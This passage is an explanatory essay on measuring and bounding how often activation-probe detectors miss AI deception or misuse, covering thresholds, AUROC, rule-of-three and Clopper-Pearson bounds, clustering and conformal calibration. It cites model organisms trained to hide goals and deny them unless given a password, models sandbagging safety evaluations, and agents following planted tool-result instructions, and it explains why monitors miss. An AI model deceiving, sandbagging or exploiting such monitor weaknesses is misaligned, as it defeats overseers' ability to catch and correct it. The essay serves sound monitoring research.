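# Bounding the miss rate of detectors that read an AI model's internals for deception or misuse

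## What a miss rate is and why it is hard to measure

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer before making its prediction. Some safety tools, called detectors, check these activations for signs that the model is deceiving someone or that a user is getting its help with something dangerous, such as a cyber attack. A detector turns the activations into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of real cases of deception or misuse in which it raises no alarm.

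Detectors read a model's activations partly because its text may hold no evidence of deception. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's deception team (2026) trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having that goal. It denied the goal convincingly under questioning, unless the questioner supplied a password. Reading activations also adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports detectors over 10,000 times cheaper than language models that did the same job about as well. Google now runs detectors of this kind in Gemini, its public chatbot.

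### From activations to an alarm

The commonest detector is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on the activations of a much larger model. Kramár and colleagues start from the simplest sort, a linear probe. The model reads a prompt of n tokens, and at one layer near the middle of the network each token j has an activation x_j, a list of numbers. The probe has a list of weights w of the same length, which it learned from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and averages over the tokens:

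s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The detector adds a constant b to the score s, uses a squashing function σ to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when σ(s + b) exceeds the threshold τ.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the probe works. If w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a prompt has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1), the tokens contribute 2, 5 and −1. These average to 2, so the probe outputs σ(2 − 1), about 0.73, which raises an alarm if τ is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9. A probe that used the highest token contribution instead of the average would output σ(5 − 1), about 0.98, and raise an alarm at either threshold. Kramár and colleagues prefer a design based on roughly this idea, which scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so that averaging does not hide one harmful request in a very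 long prompt.

People choose τ, and the choice moves the miss rate a great deal. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighed ten times as much as a missed attack. In an earlier version it weighed fifty times as much. Their preferred design missed 8.6% of short attack prompts under the later weighting and 16.7% under the earlier one, while false alarms on ordinary requests were 0.7% and 0.2%. (The weighting also influenced which of 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

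A mistake in setting the threshold can make a detector's miss rate look much lower than it is. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, which raised the miss rate from at most 4% to about 27%.

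### Counting the errors

A positive is a case in which deception or misuse is present. In a made-up example, someone runs a detector on 10,000 cases and knows which ones are positives.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Many papers instead report the 80% caught, called recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positives, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Each error rate uses only its own row of the table, so doubling the number of harmless cases would not change the miss rate.

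All of this assumes agreement on what counts as one case, which could be a message, a conversation or a whole task that a model carries out over many steps. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how much this choice matters. If a harmless task has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector's false-alarm rate is 5% per step but about 40% per task (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The miss rate also depends on the unit, because a detector that overlooks most steps of an attack may still catch the attack.

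Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can't be used alone to work out how often a detector misses.

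Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different miss rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose detectors A and B both give 100 harmless cases the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and there are also ten positives. Detector A scores nine of the positives at 105 and the last at 0, while detector B scores all ten at 90.5. AUROC is the share of the 1,000 pairs of a positive and a harmless case in which the positive scores higher. Under A, nine positives score higher than all 100 harmless cases and one scores higher than none, which makes 900 pairs. Under B, each of the ten positives scores higher than 90 harmless cases, which also makes 900, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm goes off only for scores above 99, so A misses one of the ten positives and B misses all of them.

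Real probes can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives when false alarms are kept low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. This target is broader than deception or misuse, but the miss rate is calculated the same way. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on test data it missed 57% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Gao combined a probe with a text classifier on data from the same project and got an AUROC of 0.957, but the combination missed 36% of positives at a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate to 5%. The actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary, and a looser one would have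 missed fewer positives.

In Gao's other, more extreme example, a probe had to predict whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result it had read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of 38 positives. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the AUROC is over single attempts, while each of the 38 positives is a bundle of up to ten attempts at one task. The 38 positives also fall short of the 40 that Gao had fixed beforehand as the minimum for a sound test. Even so, a reader could not have predicted from the AUROC alone that the probe would miss every positive at this threshold.

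### Test positives, deployment positives and cases without an alarm

The 20% in the table is a miss rate on test positives, which are examples assembled for testing. An operator wants the miss rate on deployment positives, which is the share of real deceptions or attacks in use that set off no alarm. The two rates agree only if the test positives resemble the real ones in whatever respects the detector responds to. In the work of Kramár and colleagues, a probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, but it missed 42% at the same threshold after another model had rewritten such prompts as stories. Both figures are valid miss rates on test positives, but either could be far from the rate among people who are really trying to misuse Gemini.

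People also confuse both of these with the chance that a case is a positive given that it raised no alarm. This is the number that "the detector found nothing, so we are probably fine" appeals to, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Write m for the miss rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Then

chance = m·b / (m·b + (1 − f)·(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the positives the detector misses, and the bottom is everything it doesn't flag. For the detector in the table, with m = 20%, f = 1% and b = 1 in 100, 20 of the 9,821 unflagged cases are positives, or about 1 in 490.

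If positives are instead 1 in 100,000 and the detector is unchanged, ten million cases contain 100 positives, of which it misses 20. Of the 9,999,900 harmless cases, about 9.9 million raise no alarm. The chance that a case without an alarm is a positive is therefore 20 in 9.9 million, or about 1 in 495,000. That is about a thousand times lower than before, even though the detector still misses 20% of positives.

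Consider a broken detector that misses every positive and still raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. At the same base rate, about 1 in 99,000 cases without an alarm would be positive, so the detector's operator could truthfully announce that 99.999% of the conversations it passed were harmless.

Test sets distort the figure in the other direction. McKenzie and colleagues balanced theirs so that half the cases were positives. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models trained or prompted to spot lies in transcripts, did the same. With the detector from the table, about one in six of the cases without an alarm in a half-and-half set would be a positive. Balancing is a sensible way to get enough positives to count, but the builders of the test set choose its base rate, so it isn't evidence of how common positives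 are in the world.

### Why positives are scarce

Harmless cases are plentiful, so false alarm rates are easy to estimate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they tested individual classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They then ran a complete system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. A linear probe screened all the traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that uses more compute. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

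A decent estimate of the false-alarm rate doesn't require checking all that traffic for hidden positives. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is a positive, a million conversations contain about ten, and mistaking all ten for harmless would shift the estimate by a thousandth of a percentage point. The same million conversations are nearly useless for estimating the miss rate. Someone would first have to find the ten or so positives, and the ones that matter most are among the roughly 990,000 conversations that set off no alarm.

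The shortage of examples is worse for deception, because the most worrying cases may not yet exist in any form that researchers can collect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and other false statements made without intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues use a looser target, a false statement that the model believes to be false, but still report having no examples from the highly capable, misaligned models (models with goals their makers did not intend) that matter most.

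So researchers create their own positive examples. Some prompt a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 instructions meant to induce a lie and with one of 64 meant to induce honesty, which gave about 5,000 samples in all. Others use role-play. In one scenario used in several studies of detectors, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Researchers can also train a model to lie, which produces a model organism, a model deliberately given a known bad trait. Cooney and colleagues built one that does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language, and denies this when asked. In all these settings, the label depends on what the model believed or intended, which may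 not be clear from a transcript. When Hopkins and colleagues had a second model check their labels of lies against the full facts, about a quarter of the labels changed.

Misuse is easier to label than deception, because whether a reply contains usable instructions for an attack is usually visible in the text, and a competent reader can judge it without a theory of the model's beliefs. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts for Kramár and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues had language models grade each reply against a list of criteria, and counted it as harmful if it met at least half as many as the reply of a model without safeguards. Labelling mistakes still happen. Requests from people defending a network look a lot like requests from people attacking one, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labels in their own data are wrong. But a second expert can read the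 same text and dispute the label.

However, real attackers are rare, and their conversations are hard to get as test data. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system at its owner's invitation. Kramár and colleagues generated their multi-turn attacks synthetically. The labels for misuse are fairly reliable, but the positive examples used to measure the miss rate are substitutes for real attacks.

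Researchers disagree about what evidence can make up for the missing cases. Some count misses on a held-out set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used to train or choose the detector, and use the count to put a statistical bound on the miss rate. Others use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranks of held-out scores. This controls an error rate for future cases as long as they are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint distribution. Some build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have the bad trait, so that they know which cases are positive. Researchers who doubt the labels argue that the field lacks trustworthy positive examples of strategic deception, and that a count of misses is hard to interpret without them. Others have people or programs search for positives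 that the detector misses, and treat the effort the search took as the evidence.

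## The case for counting misses on held-out examples

The most direct way to bound a detector's miss rate is to run it on positives it has never seen and count the misses. Suppose a tester fixes the detector and its threshold before looking at the test positives, and each positive is an independent random draw from the population that the claim is about. The detector then misses each positive independently with a probability equal to the miss rate, so the tester can use elementary probability to calculate an upper bound on that rate from the number of misses.

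The bound holds however the detector works, even if nobody understands it, and it is as valid for ten positives as for ten thousand. Using it doesn't require knowing whether a linear probe has found something like an intention to deceive or only a quirk of its training prompts. An auditor could run the test without seeing the training data.

The tester can also work out beforehand how many positives a claim will need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same statistics to tests that try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur argues that a clean result supports a definite claim, which a laboratory can calculate before it spends anything on the test, and so disagrees with critics who have concluded that such tests are close to worthless.

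### The bound when a detector misses nothing

A detector with miss rate m catches n independent positives in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so a high miss rate makes a test with no misses very unlikely. For example, a detector that misses 10% of positives would catch 59 in a row only about once in 500 tests.

The upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have probability δ, a small number that the tester picks in advance. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ = δ and solving for m gives

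m = 1 − δ^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. With 59 positives and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%.

When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so the bound is close to −ln(δ)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which is easy to work out mentally and which statisticians call the rule of three. For 59 positives the rule gives 5.1%, slightly above the exact figure, and it always overestimates the exact bound. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They stressed that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

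| Upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence | Positives needed if the detector misses none | Positives needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A bound ten times as tight takes about ten times as many positives. Lowering the confidence level reduces the number needed, though not by much. At 90% confidence, a 5% bound needs 45 positives instead of 59, according to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same formula to bound how often a system breaks a safety limit.

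Like the miss rate itself, the bound doesn't depend on how common positives are. Applying the same formula to catches instead of misses gives a lower bound on the miss rate. In Gao's test, a probe caught none of 38 positives, so the 95% lower bound on its miss rate is about 92%. Even 38 positives were enough to show that the probe was useless at that threshold.

### The bound when it misses some

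Most detectors miss something. If a detector misses k positives out of n, the bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have probability δ. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and it solves

C(n,0)·(1 − m)ⁿ + C(n,1)·m·(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k)·mᵏ·(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n positives the detector misses. With k = 0 only the first term is left, which is the formula for a clean result. For larger k there is no neat expression for m, but any statistics package will find it. Three misses in 100 give a bound of 7.6%, about two and a half times the measured rate of 3%.

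Many evaluations use a simpler formula, which treats the measured rate p as if it followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true rate. Its upper bound is p + 1.645·√(p(1 − p)/n), or 5.8% for three misses in 100. With no misses, p is zero, so the bound is zero too, even if the tester tried only one positive.

A detector with a true miss rate of 1% will catch every positive in 37% of tests with 100 positives. The normal formula gives a bound of 0% in each of those tests, so it is wrong 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It fails because it uses a symmetric curve to approximate the count of misses, which can't fall below zero and has a long tail above.

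Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for large samples.) They found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test data many times, also perform poorly. When a test has no misses, the bootstrap performs poorly because resampling the data never produces one.

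### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure. If testers used it on many detectors, the bound would be at or above the true miss rate in at least 95% of tests. It doesn't follow that a particular detector with a 5% bound has a 95% chance of missing fewer than 5% of positives.

In an invented example, a field produces 1,000 detectors, of which 990 miss 6% of positives and ten miss 1%, and someone tests each of them on 59 positives. A detector that misses 6% has a 2.6% chance of catching all 59, so about 26 of the 990 do, along with about six of the ten good ones. Around 32 detectors therefore get an upper bound of 5% on their miss rate, and for about 26 of them the bound is false. The 95% confidence guarantee still holds, because only about 26 of the 1,000 tests gave a false bound. Most of the bounds are false because good detectors were so rare that most of the perfect results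 came from luck.

Calculating the probability that this detector is good requires an estimate of how likely that was before the test. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should then move the odds. If the miss rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 458 clean trials are needed to shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the lower rate. The 299 clean trials that suffice for a 95% bound of 1% shift them by a factor of about 4.5. A reader who initially thought the higher rate was ten times as likely would still think it about twice as likely after those 299 trials.

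### Picking a winner and stopping early

The bound applies to a detector that the tester fixed in advance, but laboratories usually have several candidates. Suppose ten probes each miss exactly 5% of positives and a tester runs them all on 59 positives. Each probe has about a 5% chance of missing none. If their results were independent, at least one probe would miss none in 39% of tests. A tester who reported only that probe would give a bound just under 5%, which would be wrong each time because the probe's true miss rate is 5%.

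The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. If each of ten probes has at most a 0.5% chance of a false bound, the chance that any of them gets one is at most 5%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the zero-miss formula raises the number of positives needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 104.

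For M candidates, the rule of three becomes ln(M/δ)/n, as Colombi and colleagues note. The number of positives needed grows only logarithmically with M, so even 100 candidates need only 149. But M has to include every candidate. Colombi and colleagues study categories that have not yet turned up in a sample, and they warn that a bound that corrects only for the categories still unseen will fail too often. Similarly, if three of ten probes have no misses, the tester still has to divide δ by ten, not three.

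A tester with 104 positives could instead use 45 of them to choose among the probes and hold out the other 59 to count misses. This gives the same 5% bound without a correction, however many probes the tester tries on the first 45.

Choosing a threshold requires the same care. Lowering it until no misses remain amounts to choosing among many detectors, one for each threshold available. The more thresholds there were to try, the weaker zero misses is as evidence of a low miss rate.

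The candidates don't have to get equal shares of δ. A tester with a favourite among ten probes could give it half of the 5% and split the other half among the remaining nine. The favourite would then need 72 clean positives for a 5% bound, and each of the others would need 115. The tester must settle the shares before seeing any results. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, prove a similar result for false alarms in software that detects machine-written text. If the shares are fixed in advance, a screener may choose which detectors to run, and when to stop, based on the scores so far. If the screener instead gives the whole 5% to whichever of two independent tests looks more striking, the error rate rises to 9.75%.

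Stopping when the result looks good also raises the chance of a false bound. Suppose a detector misses exactly 5% of positives, and the tester hopes to announce a bound below that. The tester tries 59 positives and stops if there are no misses. After one miss, the tester extends the test to 93 positives and stops if there are no more misses. After two, the tester extends it to 124 and again stops if there are no more. Each of these tests, if planned alone, would have at most a 5% chance of producing a false bound. Together they produce one 9.3% of the time, and every further extension adds to that. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of positives beforehand, or by planning all three checks and giving each a third of δ, in which case the first check needs 80 positives with no misses.

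### When a thousand transcripts are worth 39

The formulas assume independent positives, and a set of transcripts can contain far fewer of these than its size suggests. Researchers often write a few scenarios and collect many responses to each. If something about a scenario makes the probe miss one lie, the probe will tend to miss most of the lies told in that scenario.

Take a test with 1,000 deceptive transcripts, 50 from each of 20 scenarios, in which the detector misses none. If the transcripts were independent, the bound would be 0.3%. To allow for clustering, survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, which is

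1 + (c − 1)·ρ

c is the number of transcripts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scenario. ρ is 0 if one miss carries no information about the others, and 1 if the detector misses either all or none of each scenario's transcripts. With c = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 transcripts give about as much information as 39 independent ones. No misses in 39 gives a bound of 7.4%, about 25 times the bound calculated as if all 1,000 were independent.

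The 7.4% figure is rough. Kaur gives the same correction but warns that putting the reduced sample size into a binomial formula is a heuristic, because the design effect is an approximation for variances. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same 20 scenarios and ρ, that model gives a bound of about 3.3%.

Both figures depend on ρ, which the test can't estimate without any misses to check for clustering. The tester can avoid guessing ρ by counting scenarios instead of transcripts. The detector had no misses in any of the 20 scenarios, so with 95% confidence it would miss something in at most 13.9% of scenarios like these. The share of transcripts it misses can't be larger than the share of scenarios in which it misses anything, so 13.9% is also a bound on the miss rate, however the transcripts within a scenario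 are related. This bound is higher than the other two, but I wouldn't trust a lower one without separate evidence about ρ.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems, shows the same choice in a real evaluation. Its test for false admissions found none among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Splitting the same components by operating regime gives 54 units and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and uses the finer count only as description.

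The right unit for counting misses depends on the claim. About half of the 5,000 samples that Cooney and colleagues collected from prompted models were lies, and the lies came from 64 instructions. If a detector caught every lie, the bound on its miss rate would be about 0.1% if the lies were independent, but 4.6% if the instruction is the unit. For a claim about untested models, the unit is the model. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, so even a detector that missed nothing in any of them would have a bound of about 21%. That bound is optimistic because all 13 came from two closely related base models.

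Published figures don't always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that the model gave a more harmful answer than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Those four failures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such an answer. The share of responses that are harmful matters more to users, but readers can't calculate it because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

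### The strategic-deception probes and their threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, counted misses for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. In the contrasting instructions, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe them in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a system prompt tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive and the user asks for a fact. The reply is a true statement without its last five words, so the assistant could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe learns only from activations on the reply, which is identical in both versions, so the difference it learns should reflect the intention to deceive.

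Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in settings unlike the training data, including the insider-trading scenario and one in which the model deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. A role-playing set, which Bajwa and Poesio reused, has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with one honest and one deceptive answer. AUROCs across the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, though Cooney and colleagues quote the figure as at least 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

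Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported performance only by copying the discrepancy they had found in the released code. The method averages the token scores within each harmless response and sets the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and set the threshold so that 1% of the token scores exceeded it. This mismatch accounts for the fall from 96% to 73.2% that Cooney and colleagues measured on the role-playing set.

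Pooling tokens can go wrong because long responses contribute most of them. In a set of 1,000 harmless responses, suppose 970 have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and 30 have ten tokens each, all scoring between 2 and 4. The short responses supply 300 of the 97,300 tokens. The top 1% is 973 tokens, which includes all 300 of these and 673 from the long responses, so the threshold falls below 1. All 30 short responses then set off the alarm, giving a false-alarm rate of at least 3% instead of the intended 1%. A threshold based on whole responses would lie between 2 and 4, and would miss a deceptive response averaging 1.5 that the pooled threshold would catch.

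The actual scores may have been different, but the error was in the same direction. Detection can fall only if the threshold rises, so the released code set the threshold too low, and more than 1% of the harmless responses must have exceeded it.

The correction was far larger than the sampling error. A detection rate of 96% on 371 deceptive responses means about 15 misses, a miss rate of 4% with a 95% upper bound of 6.2%. Chance in the choice of scenarios could therefore plausibly hide about two percentage points. The correction added nearly 23. (No whole number of responses out of 371 gives exactly 73.2%, so Cooney and colleagues may have tested a slightly different number. Even with only 100 responses, four misses would have given a bound of 8.9%.)

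More test positives would not have exposed the problem. With 100,000 deceptive responses, the bound at the old threshold would have been just above 4%, while the probe as described missed more than a quarter. The AUROC on the role-playing set, which Bajwa and Poesio give as 0.964, could not have exposed it either, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A separate count of false alarms on fresh harmless responses, scored one response at a time, could have exposed it with little effort.

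At the threshold in the code, the probe did catch about 96% of those responses, so the count was correct for the detector that ran. The mistake was in the false-alarm rate reported with it. But a bound based on such a count covers only one detector at one threshold. Cooney and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found the threshold unstable, with changes as small as the choice of layer shifting the detection rate a great deal. Anyone who retrains such a probe or moves it to another layer has a new detector and has to count its misses again.

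## The case for conformal calibration of the alarm threshold

A tester has to fix the threshold before counting misses. With conformal calibration, the operator instead starts by choosing an acceptable miss rate, say 5%, and uses the scores of held-out positives to find a threshold that keeps to it. After retraining a probe, the operator scores held-out positives again to find a new threshold.

A badly placed threshold can make an excellent probe useless. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studies why AI agents take actions that they judge unsafe, and it tests probes on a different kind of prompt from the kind used to set their thresholds. One probe on a Qwen model still ranked the new cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its balanced accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives caught and the share of harmless cases passed.)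 A new threshold, chosen on 12 scenarios and tested on 48 others, raised balanced accuracy to 0.972 with the same weights. Conformal calibration adds a guarantee about misses, which that threshold lacked.

### Setting the threshold by rank

The operator scores n held-out positives with the finished detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and picks a rank k. The detector then raises an alarm for any case that scores at or above the k-th lowest score. With k = 1 it would catch every held-out positive, and with k = 5 it would miss the four that scored lowest.

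Now a new positive arrives. If it is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the k lowest places, so

chance of a miss = k / (n + 1)

Suppose nine held-out positives score 12, 25, 31, 40, 48, 55, 63, 78 and 90. With k = 1 the threshold is 12, and the detector misses a tenth positive only if it scores lowest of the ten, which has a 1 in 10 chance. With k = 2 the threshold is 25 and the chance of a miss is 2 in 10.

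Ties can only lower the chance of a miss, because a score equal to the threshold sets off the alarm. But when many scores are tied, even the smallest possible change to the threshold can greatly change both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose language models score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 different values.

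For a 5% target, the operator uses the largest k for which k/(n + 1) is at most 5%. With 99 positives, k is 5. With fewer than 19 positives, even k = 1 gives a fraction above 5%, so the guarantee holds only if the detector raises an alarm on every input.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the detector works or on its training data, which may come from a different population, as Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) note in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. But the calibration positives and the future ones, or at least their scores, have to be exchangeable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, even though they aren't independent. Lies that researchers told a model to tell may well not be exchangeable with lies it would tell to protect a goal of its own. Experiments have to measure how far the miss rate can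 then drift, which a later section discusses.

An operator can also break exchangeability while preparing the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 deceptive transcripts, 50 from each of 20 scenarios, a transcript from a 21st scenario isn't exchangeable with the rest, because each of them shares its scenario with 49 others in the set and the new one shares its scenario with none. Ranking all 1,000 transcripts and setting k = 50 therefore doesn't guarantee a 5% miss rate on new scenarios. The operator can fix this by giving each scenario a single score, the lowest of its 50. With k = 1, the chance that the detector misses any of 50 transcripts from a new scenario is then at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

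Removing awkward examples from the calibration set causes a similar problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) keep every calibration example, including those the model got wrong, because dropping them would break exchangeability. If researchers discard the lies they find hard to label, the guarantee covers only lies that are easy to label.

### Why the calibration uses positives only

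A guarantee on the overall error rate can hold even when the detector misses every positive. In the made-up table near the start, 100 of 10,000 cases were positives. A detector that never raises an alarm would get the other 9,900 right, so its overall error rate would be 1%, which meets a 5% target.

Conformal prediction usually outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability, averaged over all cases. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies it to probes that read the internal representations of 16 models and classify statements as true, false or neither. That guarantee is an average over all statements, so it doesn't limit how often the set for a false statement leaves out "false".

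Vellore and Jha applied conformal prediction to the internal representations of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Across all the questions, the prediction sets contained the right label about as often as intended, but for the "false" class they left it out far too often. The model had labelled 906 of the 1,237 "false" examples as true, an accuracy of 26.8%. Calibrating each class separately narrowed the gap between the overall result and the result for that class, but did not close it. Separate calibration guarantees the result for each class when the data are exchangeable, so the remaining shortfall probably means that the calibration and test examples differed in some way.

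When an operator calibrates on positives alone, harmless cases don't affect the threshold, however many there are. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this approach outside language models. Each recorded run in its calibration set contains at least one true positive and supplies one score. The resulting threshold has a guaranteed level of recall if the runs are exchangeable.

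The same problem can recur among the positives, because a detector with a 5% miss rate could miss every positive of a kind that makes up 5% of them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which screens AI agents' tool calls for content that an attacker planted, therefore calibrates separately for each role that a field can play in a call. Exchangeability then has to hold only within each role. However, each group needs its own calibration cases, so a 5% target for each of five kinds of deception would require at least 95 positives instead of 19.

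### On average, or with 95% confidence

The chance k/(n + 1) is an average over which positives ended up in the calibration set and which one comes next. An operator may calibrate once and then run the detector for months, so if the calibration positives happened to score unusually high, the threshold will be too high for every later case.

When the alarm threshold is set at the k-th lowest score among n independent positives with no tied scores, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k and mean k/(n + 1). The chance that the miss rate exceeds a target α equals the chance that a detector with a miss rate of exactly α misses fewer than k of n positives. This is the same binomial sum that appears in the Clopper-Pearson formula.

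With 99 positives and k = 5, the true miss rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 5% in 44% of calibration draws. In nine draws out of ten it lies between about 2% and 9%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% has to set the threshold at the second-lowest score, because the chance of exceeding 5% is 12% with k = 3 and 3.9% with k = 2. The miss rate then averages 2%.

| Held-out positives | Rank for a 5% miss rate on average | Chance that the true miss rate then exceeds 5% | Rank for 95% confidence |
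|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 38% | none |
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 1 |
| 99 | 5 | 44% | 2 |
| 199 | 10 | 46% | 5 |
| 999 | 50 | 48% | 39 |

As the number of positives grows, the average rule's chance of exceeding its 5% target miss rate rises slowly towards a half, but the excess shrinks. With 999 positives, the true miss rate is seldom above 6.2%. The two ranks also get closer in relative terms, so requiring confidence moves the threshold less.

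With k = 1, the Clopper-Pearson sum becomes the zero-miss bound, so the number of positives needed is again 59. The bound holds even though the operator chose the threshold after seeing the scores. This is an exception to the earlier warning, and it covers choosing among thresholds for a single score by a rank fixed in advance. It works because the miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises, a fact Bates and colleagues use in their proof.

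Suppose the detector would miss exactly 5% of positives at threshold t. The operator's threshold is too high only if it lies above t, which happens only if fewer than k held-out positives score at or below t. The chance of that depends on one fixed threshold, t, so the operator doesn't need to correct for the other candidate thresholds. An operator who picks among several probes or layers must still correct for that choice.

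### Where the rule comes from

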